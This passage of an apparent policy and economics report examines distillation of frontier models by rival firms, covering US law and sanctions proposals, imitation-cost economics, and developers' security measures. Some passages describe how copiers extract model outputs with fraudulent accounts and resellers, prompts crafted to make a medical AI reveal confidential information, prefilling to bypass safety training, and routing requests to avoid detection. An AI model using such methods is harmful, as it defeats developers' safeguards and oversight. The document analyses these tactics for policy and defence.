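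Prosecutors could also charge wire fraud, which means obtaining money or property through lies sent electronically. CNAS thinks the use of fraudulent credentials may qualify. Having paid full price is a much weaker defence for a copier since *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that a lie that induces a deal can be fraud even if the victim loses nothing financially. Prosecutors would still have to convince a court that a model's answers count as property for this purpose.

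The answer depends heavily on how the copier obtained the text. A rough assessment under current American law might be:

| Source of the answers | Contract claim against the copier | Hacking or fraud claim against the copier |
|---|---|---|
| Account in its own name | Plausible, unless copyright law overrides the term | Weak |
| First account under a false name | Plausible | Plausible |
| New false accounts after a ban | Plausible | Strong |
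| Reseller using stolen credentials | Weak if the copier never accepted the terms | Strong if the copier knew |
| Saved conversations bought from a reseller | Weak | Weak unless the copier helped to obtain them |
| Text found on public web pages | None | None |

Even good evidence of copying may not show which row of the table applies. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones (Fedasiuk, 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). Such a watermark could show that a company had trained on a model's text, but not whether the company had lied to get that text.

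Lawsuits by OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, could have settled some of these points. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, under trade-secret, hacking, copyright, contract and unfair-competition law. The complaint alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompts designed to make the system reveal confidential information, and then built a copycat product. Pathway replied that OpenEvidence hadn't identified any trade secret and that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites.

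No court decided who was right. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, after Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). It settled a similar suit against Veracity Health that month (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025) and its suit against Doximity a year later (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026).

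Winning in court might not achieve much. Compensation under the CFAA mainly covers costs such as investigating and repairing the damage, not the value of a copied ability, and a court might let the copier keep selling its model. Defendants abroad are also hard to reach. In December 2024 Microsoft sued people who had resold stolen access to OpenAI models on its cloud service, and the named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain, according to CNAS.

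### What the US government has done

The White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, known as NSTM-4, creates no offence and imposes no penalty. It says the government will share information with American developers, help them coordinate their defences and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. It also calls legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The State Department then cabled American diplomats to tell them to raise the issue with other governments, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026).

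The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would go further by requiring the State Department to assess extraction campaigns regularly and publish a list of the companies behind them. Officials would then have to decide whether to put those companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, and the president could freeze their assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April, but it had not become law by 15 November, when Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. A narrower bipartisan bill, introduced in October, would have NIST, the government's standards institute, write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for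 distillation attacks*, 2026).

The administration has threatened sanctions more readily than it has used them. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). As of mid-October the government hadn't listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). On 20 November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee called for the government to "impose costs on illicit extraction". Four days later the Commerce Department listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies linked to the chip buyer Megaspeed, but over suspected diversion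 of AI chips to China rather than distillation (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

An Entity List designation might not stop a company from querying American models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for its role in modernising China's military, but Anthropic still caught it querying Claude in mid-2026. CNAS explains that the Commerce Department doesn't treat API access to a model as a controlled item. Another bill, the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683), would let the department regulate that access.

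### Proposals for sanctions

CNAS wants the president to declare a national emergency over extraction, which would allow sanctions without waiting for Congress. The government would first freeze the assets of resellers involved in documented campaigns and forbid American companies to sell model access to the Chinese developers behind them. If the campaigns continued, it would freeze the developers' assets too.

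Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes first adding the developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List, then sanctioning resellers and individual executives and engineers. Full sanctions on the companies would be a last resort. The article favors this approach over prosecution, because China would be unlikely to hand over defendants, and over sanctions for trade-secret theft, because it is unclear whether model outputs qualify as trade secrets. It acknowledges that full sanctions could disrupt businesses that use Chinese AI, and that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals.

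The CNAS order seems better suited to the problem, because many copiers share the same resellers and its first step would do little harm to American users of Chinese models. But resellers can close and reopen under new names, so the order might achieve less than intended. Sokhansanj suspects that sanctions are better at punishing distillation than stopping it.

### Should outputs become property?

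These sanctions proposals target how copiers get access, and H.R. 8283 also defines extraction by the use of unauthorised access. None would make outputs property. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies came closer in testimony to Congress in May 2025, when he recommended criminalising intentional distillation that violates terms of service, Just Security reports. In effect, that would let each developer decide what counts as a crime through its own terms.

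The advantage of a property right over the law on fraud is that a developer could sue anyone who trained on its model's answers, including a company that bought saved conversations and never opened an account. An American court could then stop that company, or an American cloud provider, from selling the resulting model in the United States, even if the court couldn't reach the people who had sent the queries.

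The main argument for such a right is that copiers free-ride, since they can buy a model's answers for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to develop. The unfairness is easy to see, but whether copying reduces investment is a question for economic models. Supporters of tougher action also argue that copied abilities may reach China's military without the original developer's safeguards. Just Security cites research documenting dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

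The security argument supports sanctions much better than a property right. Such a right would apply equally to a hospital, a university and a Chinese military supplier, and Chinese courts would have no reason to enforce it. It would also let developers authorise sales that damage security if the buyer paid enough.

The new right could severely affect research. Model-written text is common on the web, so any developer that trains on web pages could infringe the right by accident, as DeepSeek might have done with V3. Open research projects such as Olmo 3 and Stanford's early model Alpaca also used GPT models' outputs. Fedasiuk, who favours sanctions on Chinese companies that commit fraud, warns that preventing distillation altogether would protect two or three frontier developers at the expense of everyone else. Large developers could license outputs from one another, while small ones would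 have to pay for them or do without.

Critics also accuse the developers of a double standard, because they trained their own models on other people's work, often without permission. Fudan University points to Anthropic, which allegedly downloaded about 7 million pirated books and agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. Fudan also cites the American company behind Cursor, which built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This example is less convincing because Moonshot had released those weights for anyone to download, so the company didn't need false accounts to get them.

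Just Security replies that authors can sue American developers in American courts, that the Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to evade access controls, and that the government has a security interest whatever the developers did. These are good reasons to punish fraud, but they don't justify owning outputs. When authors sued Anthropic, the judge found that training on lawfully acquired books could be fair use, but let the claims over pirated copies proceed. On that reasoning, the problem was how Anthropic got the books, not that it learned from them. Developers can hardly rely on that distinction for books, which have human authors and copyright, and then demand control over learning from model outputs, which usually have neither.

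Sokhansanj would apply much the same distinction to copiers. Under this proposal, the government would help developers detect fraudulent accounts, give them limited protection from antitrust law so that they could warn one another, and build CFAA cases against companies that return after a ban. It would also have CAISI study how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities before considering stronger measures. Fedasiuk takes a similar position but puts more emphasis on sanctions, and expects that ending extraction would slow Chinese progress without stopping it.

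In the summer of 2026, after Kimi K3's release, a group speaking for smaller technology companies raised a related objection, urging President Trump not to ban Chinese open models, which many software developers now rely on. A ban would punish those developers for extraction they had no part in, and it would also remove models that owe little to extraction. The companies have an obvious interest in cheap models, but the evidence that distillation explains China's progress is too weak to justify harming them with a ban.

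Targeting fraud would barely affect some copying. An American or European competitor could open an account in its own name, pay the list price and train on the answers. The developer could close the account and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but the competitor would keep the text it had already collected.

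## What economic models say about copying and investment

If the law can't stop a rival from training on a model's answers, the effect of copying on investment depends on how much the developer earns before the rival catches up. Economists have studied the same problem in other industries for decades, and their results differ.

### Why companies underinvest in knowledge

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the standard explanation of why copying can discourage investment in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Knowledge is expensive to produce but often very cheap to pass on. Without legal protection, a single customer can end the seller's monopoly by reproducing the knowledge at little or no cost. The inventor could keep the knowledge secret, but another company might be better able to exploit it, and using it in production reveals some of it anyway. Arrow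 didn't expect the law to solve this completely, because it is very hard to define one item of information and tell it apart from similar ones.

Risk also discourages investment, because nobody can know in advance what research will find. Insuring investors against failure would weaken their incentive to succeed. Knowledge also costs the same to produce however many people use it, so any price above the cost of passing it on excludes some people who would benefit. Free copying therefore makes the best use of existing models but gives nobody a reason to pay to develop new ones.

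A frontier model fits this account only partly. The developer sells answers but keeps the weights and methods, so a customer who wants to compete still has to build a model. How badly Arrow's problem affects developers depends on the full cost of building that model and how long it takes.

### What imitation cost in other industries

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner made the first systematic measurements of imitation costs and times in 1981, using 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that legal imitation cost 65% as much as the original innovation on average and took 70% as long. For 14 of the products no imitator had appeared yet, so the innovators supplied estimates. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original innovation.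 One in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to develop, often because the innovator had know-how from related products that its patents didn't reveal.

The laboratory budgeted earlier spends only about 6% as much as the original developer, which looks unusually cheap by this standard, but Mansfield's ratio covers more costs. It includes the factory and the marketing launch, which an imitator also has to pay for. The nearest equivalent in AI is the computers that serve customers, which the laboratory's budget leaves out. If the developer and the laboratory each spent another $5 billion on them, the ratio would rise to 53%. A follower with few customers would need to spend far less on computers, so its ratio would stay lower.

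Companies kept introducing products that others could copy. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that competitors imitated about 60% of the patented innovations in one sample within four years. Outside the drug industry, companies said they would have introduced more than three-quarters of their patented innovations even without a patent. They also invested without capturing most of the benefit. In a separate sample of 17 innovations, the median rate of return was 25% for the innovator and 56% for society. All these products had reached the market, so the samples leave out any that companies abandoned because they would have been too easy to copy.

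In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) surveyed managers at 1,478 American industrial research laboratories in 1994. They asked for what share of the laboratories' innovations each method of protecting profits had been effective.

| Method | New products | New processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 52.8% | 38.4% |
| Secrecy | 51.0% | 50.6% |
| Manufacturing capabilities | 45.6% | 43.0% |
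| Sales and service | 42.7% | 30.7% |
| Patents | 34.8% | 23.3% |
| Other legal methods | 20.7% | 15.4% |

The reason managers gave most often for not patenting an invention was that rivals could legally design around the patent. Many also didn't want to disclose the information a patent requires. Secrecy had become much more important since a similar survey in 1983, when it ranked below the other main methods for protecting products.

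Lead time protects products better than processes, perhaps because competitors can examine a product once it is on sale, while a process can stay inside the factory. A frontier developer's product is its model's answers, and its process is the training recipe it keeps in-house, so the survey suggests it would rely on lead time for the answers and secrecy for the recipe. The percentages count all innovations equally, though, and a single patent can protect most of a company's profit.

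### When copying becomes cheap enough to do harm

Samuelson and Scotchmer (2002) argue in *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* that the right to take a product apart and copy it rarely harms innovation, because copying is usually expensive, slow or both. Either is enough to protect the inventor, since a copier that spends nearly as much as the inventor can't undercut it by much, and a copier that takes years leaves the inventor time to recover its costs. Even a skilled copier has to notice that the product is worth copying, work out how it was made, develop its own version and bring it to market.

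Boat hulls were an exception, because a builder could use a competitor's finished hull to form a mould and produce identical hulls without designing anything. Twelve American states banned this method of copying manufactured goods. The Supreme Court struck down Florida's ban in 1989, and Congress created a separate protection for hull designs in 1998. Samuelson and Scotchmer think a ban can make economic sense if it covers only new designs with some originality and lasts just long enough for designers to recover their investment. Florida's law had no time limit, and the company that relied on it had been selling its hull for about eight years before a competitor copied it.

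Congress took a more careful approach to computer chips in 1984. Competitors may copy a chip's layout to study it and use what they learn in a new chip, but they must do some design work of their own. This requirement raises their costs and gives the original designer more time.

Distillation is like moulding a hull in that the copier uses the finished product directly and doesn't need to understand how the original was made. But the result isn't identical, and a copier that wants a competitive model still has to do a lot of development, as a chip designer does. Samuelson and Scotchmer's test is whether the original developer can still recover its costs, so distilling one narrow skill may be harmless even if copying a whole product line isn't. If protection is justified at all, it only needs to last months, which is less time than most lawsuits take, because a frontier version's revenue share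 halves within about twelve weeks of its initial rise.

Samuelson and Scotchmer also note that licensing can save both sides the expense of copying. The inventor can't charge much more for a licence than the other company would lose, in money and time, by copying without one. A developer selling the right to train on its model's answers would therefore get little for it unless its defences made unlicensed copying slow or expensive.

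### When imitation speeds up invention

*Sequential innovation, patents, and imitation* (Bessen and Maskin, 2009) argues that copying can also increase innovation. Its model covers industries where each invention builds on the last and different companies try different approaches. For example, the VisiCalc spreadsheet led to Lotus 1-2-3, which led to Microsoft's Excel. An imitator that learns from the current product may find an improvement the original inventor would have missed, and the inventor can then build on it.

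A small invented example shows how the inventor itself can gain. Suppose each invention in a series earns $100 million, and the series continues only as long as somebody succeeds at the next step. A company working alone succeeds half the time, so it can expect

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + \dots = 1$$

invention, worth $100 million. Two companies with independent approaches have a 75% chance that at least one of them succeeds, and the same sum then gives three inventions. If they share the profits equally, each expects $150 million. But if competition reduces the inventor's profit to $30 million per invention, it expects only $90 million and would prefer not to have been imitated. AI research wouldn't stop after one failure, so the real gain from having a second company is probably smaller than in the example.

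Bessen and Maskin assume that imitators sell somewhat different products, and that entering the market costs money or takes time. They accept that the inventor would need some protection if copying were free and instant. An inventor that doesn't know how much a rival could earn may ask too much for a license and end up with no deal, so licensing can't be relied on to provide the benefits of imitation without the losses.

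Their evidence is that American courts greatly strengthened software patents in the 1980s and 1990s, and the companies that acquired most of the new patents then reduced their research spending relative to sales. This counts against the idea that stronger protection always increases research, but it doesn't show that imitation had kept research spending high.

AI development builds on earlier work, and followers have contributed new methods, such as DeepSeek's approach to reinforcement learning. Distillation fits the theory less well than open publication does, because it mainly gives the copier abilities that the teacher model already has and may make competing models more alike. The theory supports distillation best when a copier uses a rival's answers to catch up and then does original research that others can learn from.

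Arrow had another reason to think that competition encourages invention. A protected monopolist that introduces something better replaces its own profits, so it gains less than a newcomer would. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a month from its current model and could earn $600 million from a better one. Replacing the current model would gain it $100 million a month. If copying had already cut the current model's earnings to $150 million, the gain would be $450 million. Copying can therefore make a developer more eager to release its next model but less confident of recovering the cost.

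### How long a lead a developer needs

A simple model of a single investment shows when copying changes the decision. A developer spends $F$ to create a frontier model. It then earns $\pi$ a month, after the cost of serving customers, during a lead of $T$ months. Once rivals match the model, its earnings fall to a fraction $\phi$ of $\pi$, through lost customers, lower prices or both. At month $L$ the model becomes obsolete and earns nothing more. The developer invests if

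$$\pi\,[\,T + \phi(L-T)\,] \geq F$$

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) uses a more general version of this condition, in which a supplier trains a model if its profit per unit of usage, multiplied by lifetime usage, covers the training cost.

Rearranging the condition gives the shortest lead that makes the investment worthwhile:

$$T \geq \frac{F/\pi - \phi L}{1-\phi}$$

This example uses $F$ = $2 billion, $\pi$ = $500 million, $\phi$ = 0.3 and $L$ = 8 months, which are illustrative numbers and don't describe any particular company. To break even, the developer needs the equivalent of four months at full earnings. If rivals matched the model on its first day, the developer would still earn $0.3 \times 8 = 2.4$ months' worth. Each month of lead adds 0.7 months' worth, so the developer needs a lead of $(4 - 2.4)/0.7$, or about 2.3 months.

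The break-even lead is quite sensitive to what happens after rivals catch up:

| Share of earnings kept after copying | Obsolete after 6 months | After 8 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 months | 3.6 months | 3.1 months |
| 30% | 3.1 months | 2.3 months | 0.6 months |
| 50% | 2.0 months | None needed | None needed |

A developer that keeps half its earnings after rivals catch up needs no lead if its model stays useful for eight months, but a developer that keeps a tenth of its earnings needs a lead of more than three months in every case.

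Copying also matters only for projects in a certain price range. With the original values of $\pi$, $\phi$ and $L$, a model that costs less than $1.2 billion pays for itself even without a lead, while one that costs more than $4 billion loses money even if nobody copies it. Between those figures, whether the developer invests depends on the length of the lead. The most expensive projects in that range need the longest leads, so shorter leads would stop those first.

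The risk Arrow described makes the problem worse. With a four-month lead, the $2 billion model earns $2.6 billion if it succeeds, so the developer should invest only if the chance of success is at least 77%. If nobody copied the model, it would earn $4 billion, and a 50% chance would be enough. Copying therefore discourages uncertain research more than routine scaling. A large developer can spread the risk over many projects, as Arrow noted, but it still needs enough successes to pay for the failures.

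Less investment would not necessarily be a loss to society, because some of each new model's profit comes from customers it takes from rivals. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this transfer is about three-quarters as large as the benefit customers receive beyond what they pay. If so, companies invest too little in building better models, though this result depends on the study's assumptions about demand and pricing.

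### What an extra month of lead is worth

The developer's total earnings can also be written as

$$\pi\,[\,\phi L + (1-\phi)T\,]$$

so each extra month of lead adds $\pi(1-\phi)$. In the example that is $350 million. It is less than a full month's earnings because the developer would have kept 30% of them anyway.

A developer should pay no more than this figure for secrecy or other protection. A measure that delays rivals by two weeks is worth about $175 million for this one model, so if it costs $200 million in security, lost sales and slower research, the developer is better off without it. A measure that also protects later models can be worth more. Anton and Yao (2004) study why companies tend to rely more on secrecy for more significant inventions. One simple reason is that, in the formula above, doubling $\pi$ doubles the value of each month gained.

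Weak protection against copying can be more profitable than strong protection. In a model by the economist Emeric Henry, innovators pay to make their products hard to copy, and the methods that earn them the most are generally expensive and don't protect very well. One plausible reason is that an imitator who breaks the protection won't pay to protect its own copy, so each imitator would rather wait for another to go first, and this delay protects the innovator.

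### What a month's delay costs

Suppose the developer has finished its model and wants another month to test it before release. The delay doesn't change when the model becomes obsolete, because better models will arrive at the same time regardless. The cost of waiting depends on how rivals catch up.

If rivals can only copy the model after its release, the delay postpones their progress too. The developer still gets its full lead of $T$ months and loses one month at the end of the model's life, when it would have earned only $\phi\pi$, or $150 million in the example. If rivals advance independently, they reach the same level on the same date despite the delay, so the developer loses a month of its lead, which costs the full $\pi$, or $500 million.

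With an original lead of four months, total earnings would be:

| Delay | Rivals copy only after release | Rivals advance independently |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| One month | $2.45 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Two months | $2.3 billion | $1.6 billion |

By this point the developer has spent the $2 billion, so it would release the model late rather than abandon it. But a developer that expected a two-month delay wouldn't have started the project if its rivals were advancing independently. If its rivals depended on copying, it would still have expected a profit of $300 million.

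Copying therefore has two opposite effects on caution. It leaves a developer with less money for everything, including tests, but it also means the developer loses less by waiting, because rivals who depend on its model's answers have to wait too. A developer that says it can't delay because rivals will overtake it is assuming that they can advance without its help. That argument would be much weaker if extraction were the main source of their progress.

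Real rivals do both. Let $s$ be the number of months by which a one-month delay postpones their arrival, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they only copy. The delay then costs

$$\pi\,[\,1 - s(1-\phi)\,]$$

At $s$ = 0.5 that is $325 million. For most releases $s$ is probably well below 1, because several frontier developers compete and a delay at one does little to slow the others. It should be higher for an ability that only one developer has.

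Better defences against copying can raise the cost of each month's delay, because the remaining threat comes from independent rivals. But by lengthening the developer's lead, these defences can still make caution more affordable overall. With a six-month lead over independent rivals, the developer would earn $3.3 billion. After a two-month delay, it would still earn $2.3 billion, enough to cover the original investment.

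The assumption that a model becomes obsolete on a fixed date also matters. If the developer's own next model would replace it, and that model is also delayed by a month, the developer mostly receives the income later rather than losing it. But rivals' newer versions take about four-fifths of the revenue share that a frontier version loses, so a fixed date is the better assumption for most developers.

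### What a fuller model would change

The simple model treats $\phi$ as a constant, but $\phi$ depends on how many rivals catch up and how they compete. Several nearly identical copies could push the price down to the cost of serving customers, which would reduce $\phi$ to zero. The break-even lead would then rise from 2.3 months to 4, and an extra month of lead would be worth the full $500 million. Delaying release by a month would cost nothing if rivals can copy only after release. A trusted brand, long contracts and the trouble of switching all raise $\phi$ because they help the original developer keep customers after its technical lead has gone.

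The experience customers gain with a model during its developer's lead can also benefit the developer after the lead ends. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) studies a developer whose model a customer uses to build an application before a rival offers an alternative. As people use the application, the customer learns to adapt that particular model at lower cost, which gives it a reason to stay. The developer chooses its fee and its openness, meaning how much information and how many tools it publishes to help customers adapt the model. Greater openness attracts more use now but also makes a rival's model easier to adopt later.

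When customers learn little, the developer in this model does best by being fully open and charging a high fee, even though the customer will eventually leave. When customers learn more, the developer keeps the fee high but restricts openness to make leaving harder. When they learn a great deal, it lowers the fee and opens up again, because the customer's experience is enough to make them stay. A rule forcing full openness could lead the developer to give up on keeping the customer and raise its fee, which could leave customers and developers worse off in total.

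Xu and colleagues model information that a developer chooses to publish, not answers that a rival collects, so their results don't apply directly to distillation. But their account of learning is relevant to the value of a lead. If each extra month of lead raised the share of earnings the developer later keeps by two percentage points, the next month at a four-month lead would be worth about $380 million instead of $350 million. They also find that a developer has more trouble keeping a customer whose experience carries over to other models. Distillation may make experience more likely to carry over, because prompts and tests written for the teacher will probably work better on a student trained to behave like it.

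A copier can also overtake the developer it copied. If the copier's improved model makes the original obsolete after six months instead of eight, the break-even lead rises to 3.1 months. But if the copier publishes its improvements, the original developer can use them to reduce $F$ for its next model. If $F$ fell from $2 billion to $1.5 billion and the model again lasted eight months, the break-even lead would fall to about 0.9 months.

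## How developers guard weights and limit what they reveal

To extend its lead, a developer can make its weights harder to steal and its answers less useful to copiers. API access was partly a security measure. According to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it sold access to its best models through an API so that the weights and source code would "remain controlled". Customers still received the models' answers, which developers have since restricted too.

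### Five levels of weight security

The usual measure of weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American policy research institute. It identifies 38 kinds of attack, estimates which attackers could carry out each one, and defines five security levels according to the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker |
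|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and malicious insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in their routine operations |
| 5 | The same states, in their top-priority operations |

Strong protection against one kind of attack doesn't help against the others. RAND also counted five settings where developers have to protect weights, including training, research and the public API, according to Fierce Network's *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*. The API is hard to protect because the computers that answer customers need the weights. SecurityWeek reported that RAND doubted the methods available in 2024 could secure future models that had to interact with the internet.

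Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it will maintain or improve the protections it calls ASL-3. It first applied them to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Under an earlier version of the policy, summarised in ETO's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, they were meant to stop non-state attackers from stealing model weights.

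Anthropic thinks some future models will probably need security at about RAND's level 4, including models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons and models that could automate AI research. But it recommends this for the whole industry and won't commit to doing it alone. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

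### What more security costs

The main drawback of the higher levels may be slower research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, including separation from outside networks. Anthropic ran work in these prototypes to measure how much productivity it would lose, but has published no figure. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it was planning to run models in isolated environments in the near future, though that is easier than isolating a whole research staff.

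Even a small slowdown could be expensive. If isolation slowed a six-month project by 10%, the model would come out 18 days late. For the developer in the earlier example, which earns $500 million a month during its lead, the delay would cost $300 million if rivals were advancing independently and $90 million if they could only copy the model after its release.

Anthropic also aims to complete most of a long list of smaller improvements by July 2027. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres because it is building more of its own.

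### Two incidents in October 2026

On 9 October, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room. Officials said the engineer wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

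Later that month Cathedral, a security start-up, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. The agents entered through third-party software for sales, personnel and IT. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents reached pay details, meeting transcripts and messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said the agents never reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security.

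Neither incident is known to have exposed weights, but both put conversations at risk, and conversations can reveal methods. Knowledge of methods is much harder to protect than a file of weights because it is spread among a developer's staff, meetings and messages. A later RAND report also concluded that such knowledge is harder to protect, and identified 44 ways to steal it. RAND added that many frontier developers may already take the more basic precautions.

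### What customers can no longer see or do

Developers have restricted their outputs step by step, and copying was only sometimes the reason they gave.

| Restriction | Reason the developer gave | Did it mention copying? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning (2024) | User experience, monitoring and competitive advantage | Indirectly |
| OpenAI and Google limit token probabilities (2024) | Researchers had used them to recover part of a model | Yes, copying of weights |
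| OpenAI asks some API customers for identity documents (2025) | Unsafe use | No, observers inferred it |
| Anthropic bans sales to Chinese-owned companies (2025) | National security | Yes, as a secondary reason |
| Anthropic stops customers from writing the start of an answer (2026) | None that researchers report | No |
| Anthropic checks some accounts more strictly (2026) | False accounts used for extraction | Yes |
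| Anthropic monitors for bulk collection (2026) | Extraction | Yes |

OpenAI and Anthropic now give customers summaries of their models' reasoning. Libon and colleagues point out that summaries also reduce waiting times, so preventing copying may not be the only motive. CNAS, however, says many American developers hide the reasoning because they recognise that copiers could train on it.

According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, revealed two measures unknown to customers. One summarised the model's reasoning between uses of software tools. The other added descriptions of tools that don't exist to the model's instructions, so someone who trained their own model on such a session could teach it to call those tools. In February 2026 Anthropic had said it was developing safeguards to make outputs less useful for copying without making them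 worse for customers, but gave no details.

Anthropic removed prefilling, the option for users to write the start of the model's answer, with Claude Opus 4.6, though DeepSeek still offers it. Prefilling helped copiers get around altered outputs in the tests described earlier, but it can also help people get around a model's safety training. Anthropic could have removed it for either reason.

OpenAI introduced its identity checks a few months after it first complained about DeepSeek, so observers connected the two. Anthropic said it tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because copiers had most often used those routes to set up false accounts.

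Developers look for patterns across accounts because a single request rarely reveals copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful, well-explained data analysis, which becomes suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in the same rhythm. Anthropic has trained classifiers to recognise such patterns, and others to detect prompts meant to draw out a model's reasoning.

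### Selling the best model to fewer customers

A developer can also withhold its strongest model from general release. In 2026, Anthropic first offered Claude Mythos to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, which it later extended to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. The stated purpose was to let defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers had an equally good model for hacking. The programme also protects against copying, although Anthropic didn't present it that way. A copier would struggle to hide thousands of false accounts among a few hundred vetted customers.

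Selective release costs less than waiting, because the selected customers pay. As in the earlier example, suppose rivals match the model four months after its release, the developer then keeps 30% of its earnings, and the model becomes obsolete after eight months. For the first two months, the developer sells only to selected customers and earns 30% of what a general release would bring in. If rivals can copy the model only after its general release, the restriction costs nothing overall, because the developer keeps its full four-month lead and the $300 million from selected customers offsets the $300 million lost at the end of the model's life. If rivals are advancing independently, the restriction costs $700 million.

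Selective release makes the most commercial sense for an ability that no other developer has. It makes much less sense for an ordinary coding model, because customers would switch to one of the several companies that sell something similar.

### Is it still worth guarding the weights?

American companies have invested heavily in protecting their models' weights, but CNAS points out that a copier can bypass those defences without obtaining the weights. If a model's abilities can be copied through its API anyway, guarding the weights should be worth less.

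The earlier model can put a number on this. Suppose a thief steals a model on the day of its release and sells it immediately, which ends the developer's lead. The developer loses the extra earnings from that lead, so a security measure that reduces the chance of theft by $\Delta p$ is worth

$$\Delta p \times \pi\,(1-\phi)\,T$$

If a developer earns $500 million a month ($\pi$) during an eight-month lead ($T$) and keeps a share $\phi$ of 0.3 of those earnings afterwards, a measure that makes theft ten percentage points less likely is worth $280 million. The same measure is worth $140 million if copying through the API has already cut the lead to four months, and it would be worth nothing if copying were instant.

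But the formula leaves out the difference in quality between a stolen model and a copied one. Stolen weights are a complete model that works immediately, including every ability that a copier wouldn't have thought to query. The thief pays none of the original training cost and avoids most of the $295 million that the laboratory described earlier would spend on an inferior copy. Stolen weights are also a better teacher for distillation, because the thief gets the full reasoning and every token probability, without usage limits or monitoring.

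The formula also measures time from a model's release. Before then, rivals can't copy the model through an API, so API copying doesn't reduce the value of guarding unreleased weights. Anthropic seems to have held the model behind Fable 5 for nearly four months before releasing it. A rival that stole the weights during that time could have reached the market first.

A criminal gang or a military unit may have the computers to run a stolen model but no staff who could train a copy through the API. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) counts the unauthorised removal of weights as a critical safety incident, which reflects a concern with public harm as well as lost sales.

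Cheap copying therefore weakens the commercial reason for guarding a model already on sale, especially one with no unusually dangerous abilities, but it hardly affects the reasons for guarding unreleased or dangerous models. Anthropic's conduct fits this, since it added to its security goals in October 2026, a month after reporting that Alibaba alone had sent Claude 151 million queries.

### Why one developer can't stop copying alone

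A developer can restrict its own API, but it doesn't control the cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft, that also sell its model. These companies often don't show the developer their customers' requests, and they have less reason than the developer to look for copiers. According to CNAS, their business doesn't depend on any particular model staying ahead, and they also host open-weight models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

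Marketplaces such as OpenRouter make a copying campaign even harder to detect. OpenRouter can send its customers' requests under its own credentials, so the developer sees only OpenRouter. OpenRouter knows who the customer is but has no duty to tell anyone. It lets customers restrict their requests to models whose developers permit distillation, but a copier can leave that setting off. Copiers can also route requests with free software on their own computers, which leaves no intermediary company for a developer to ask.

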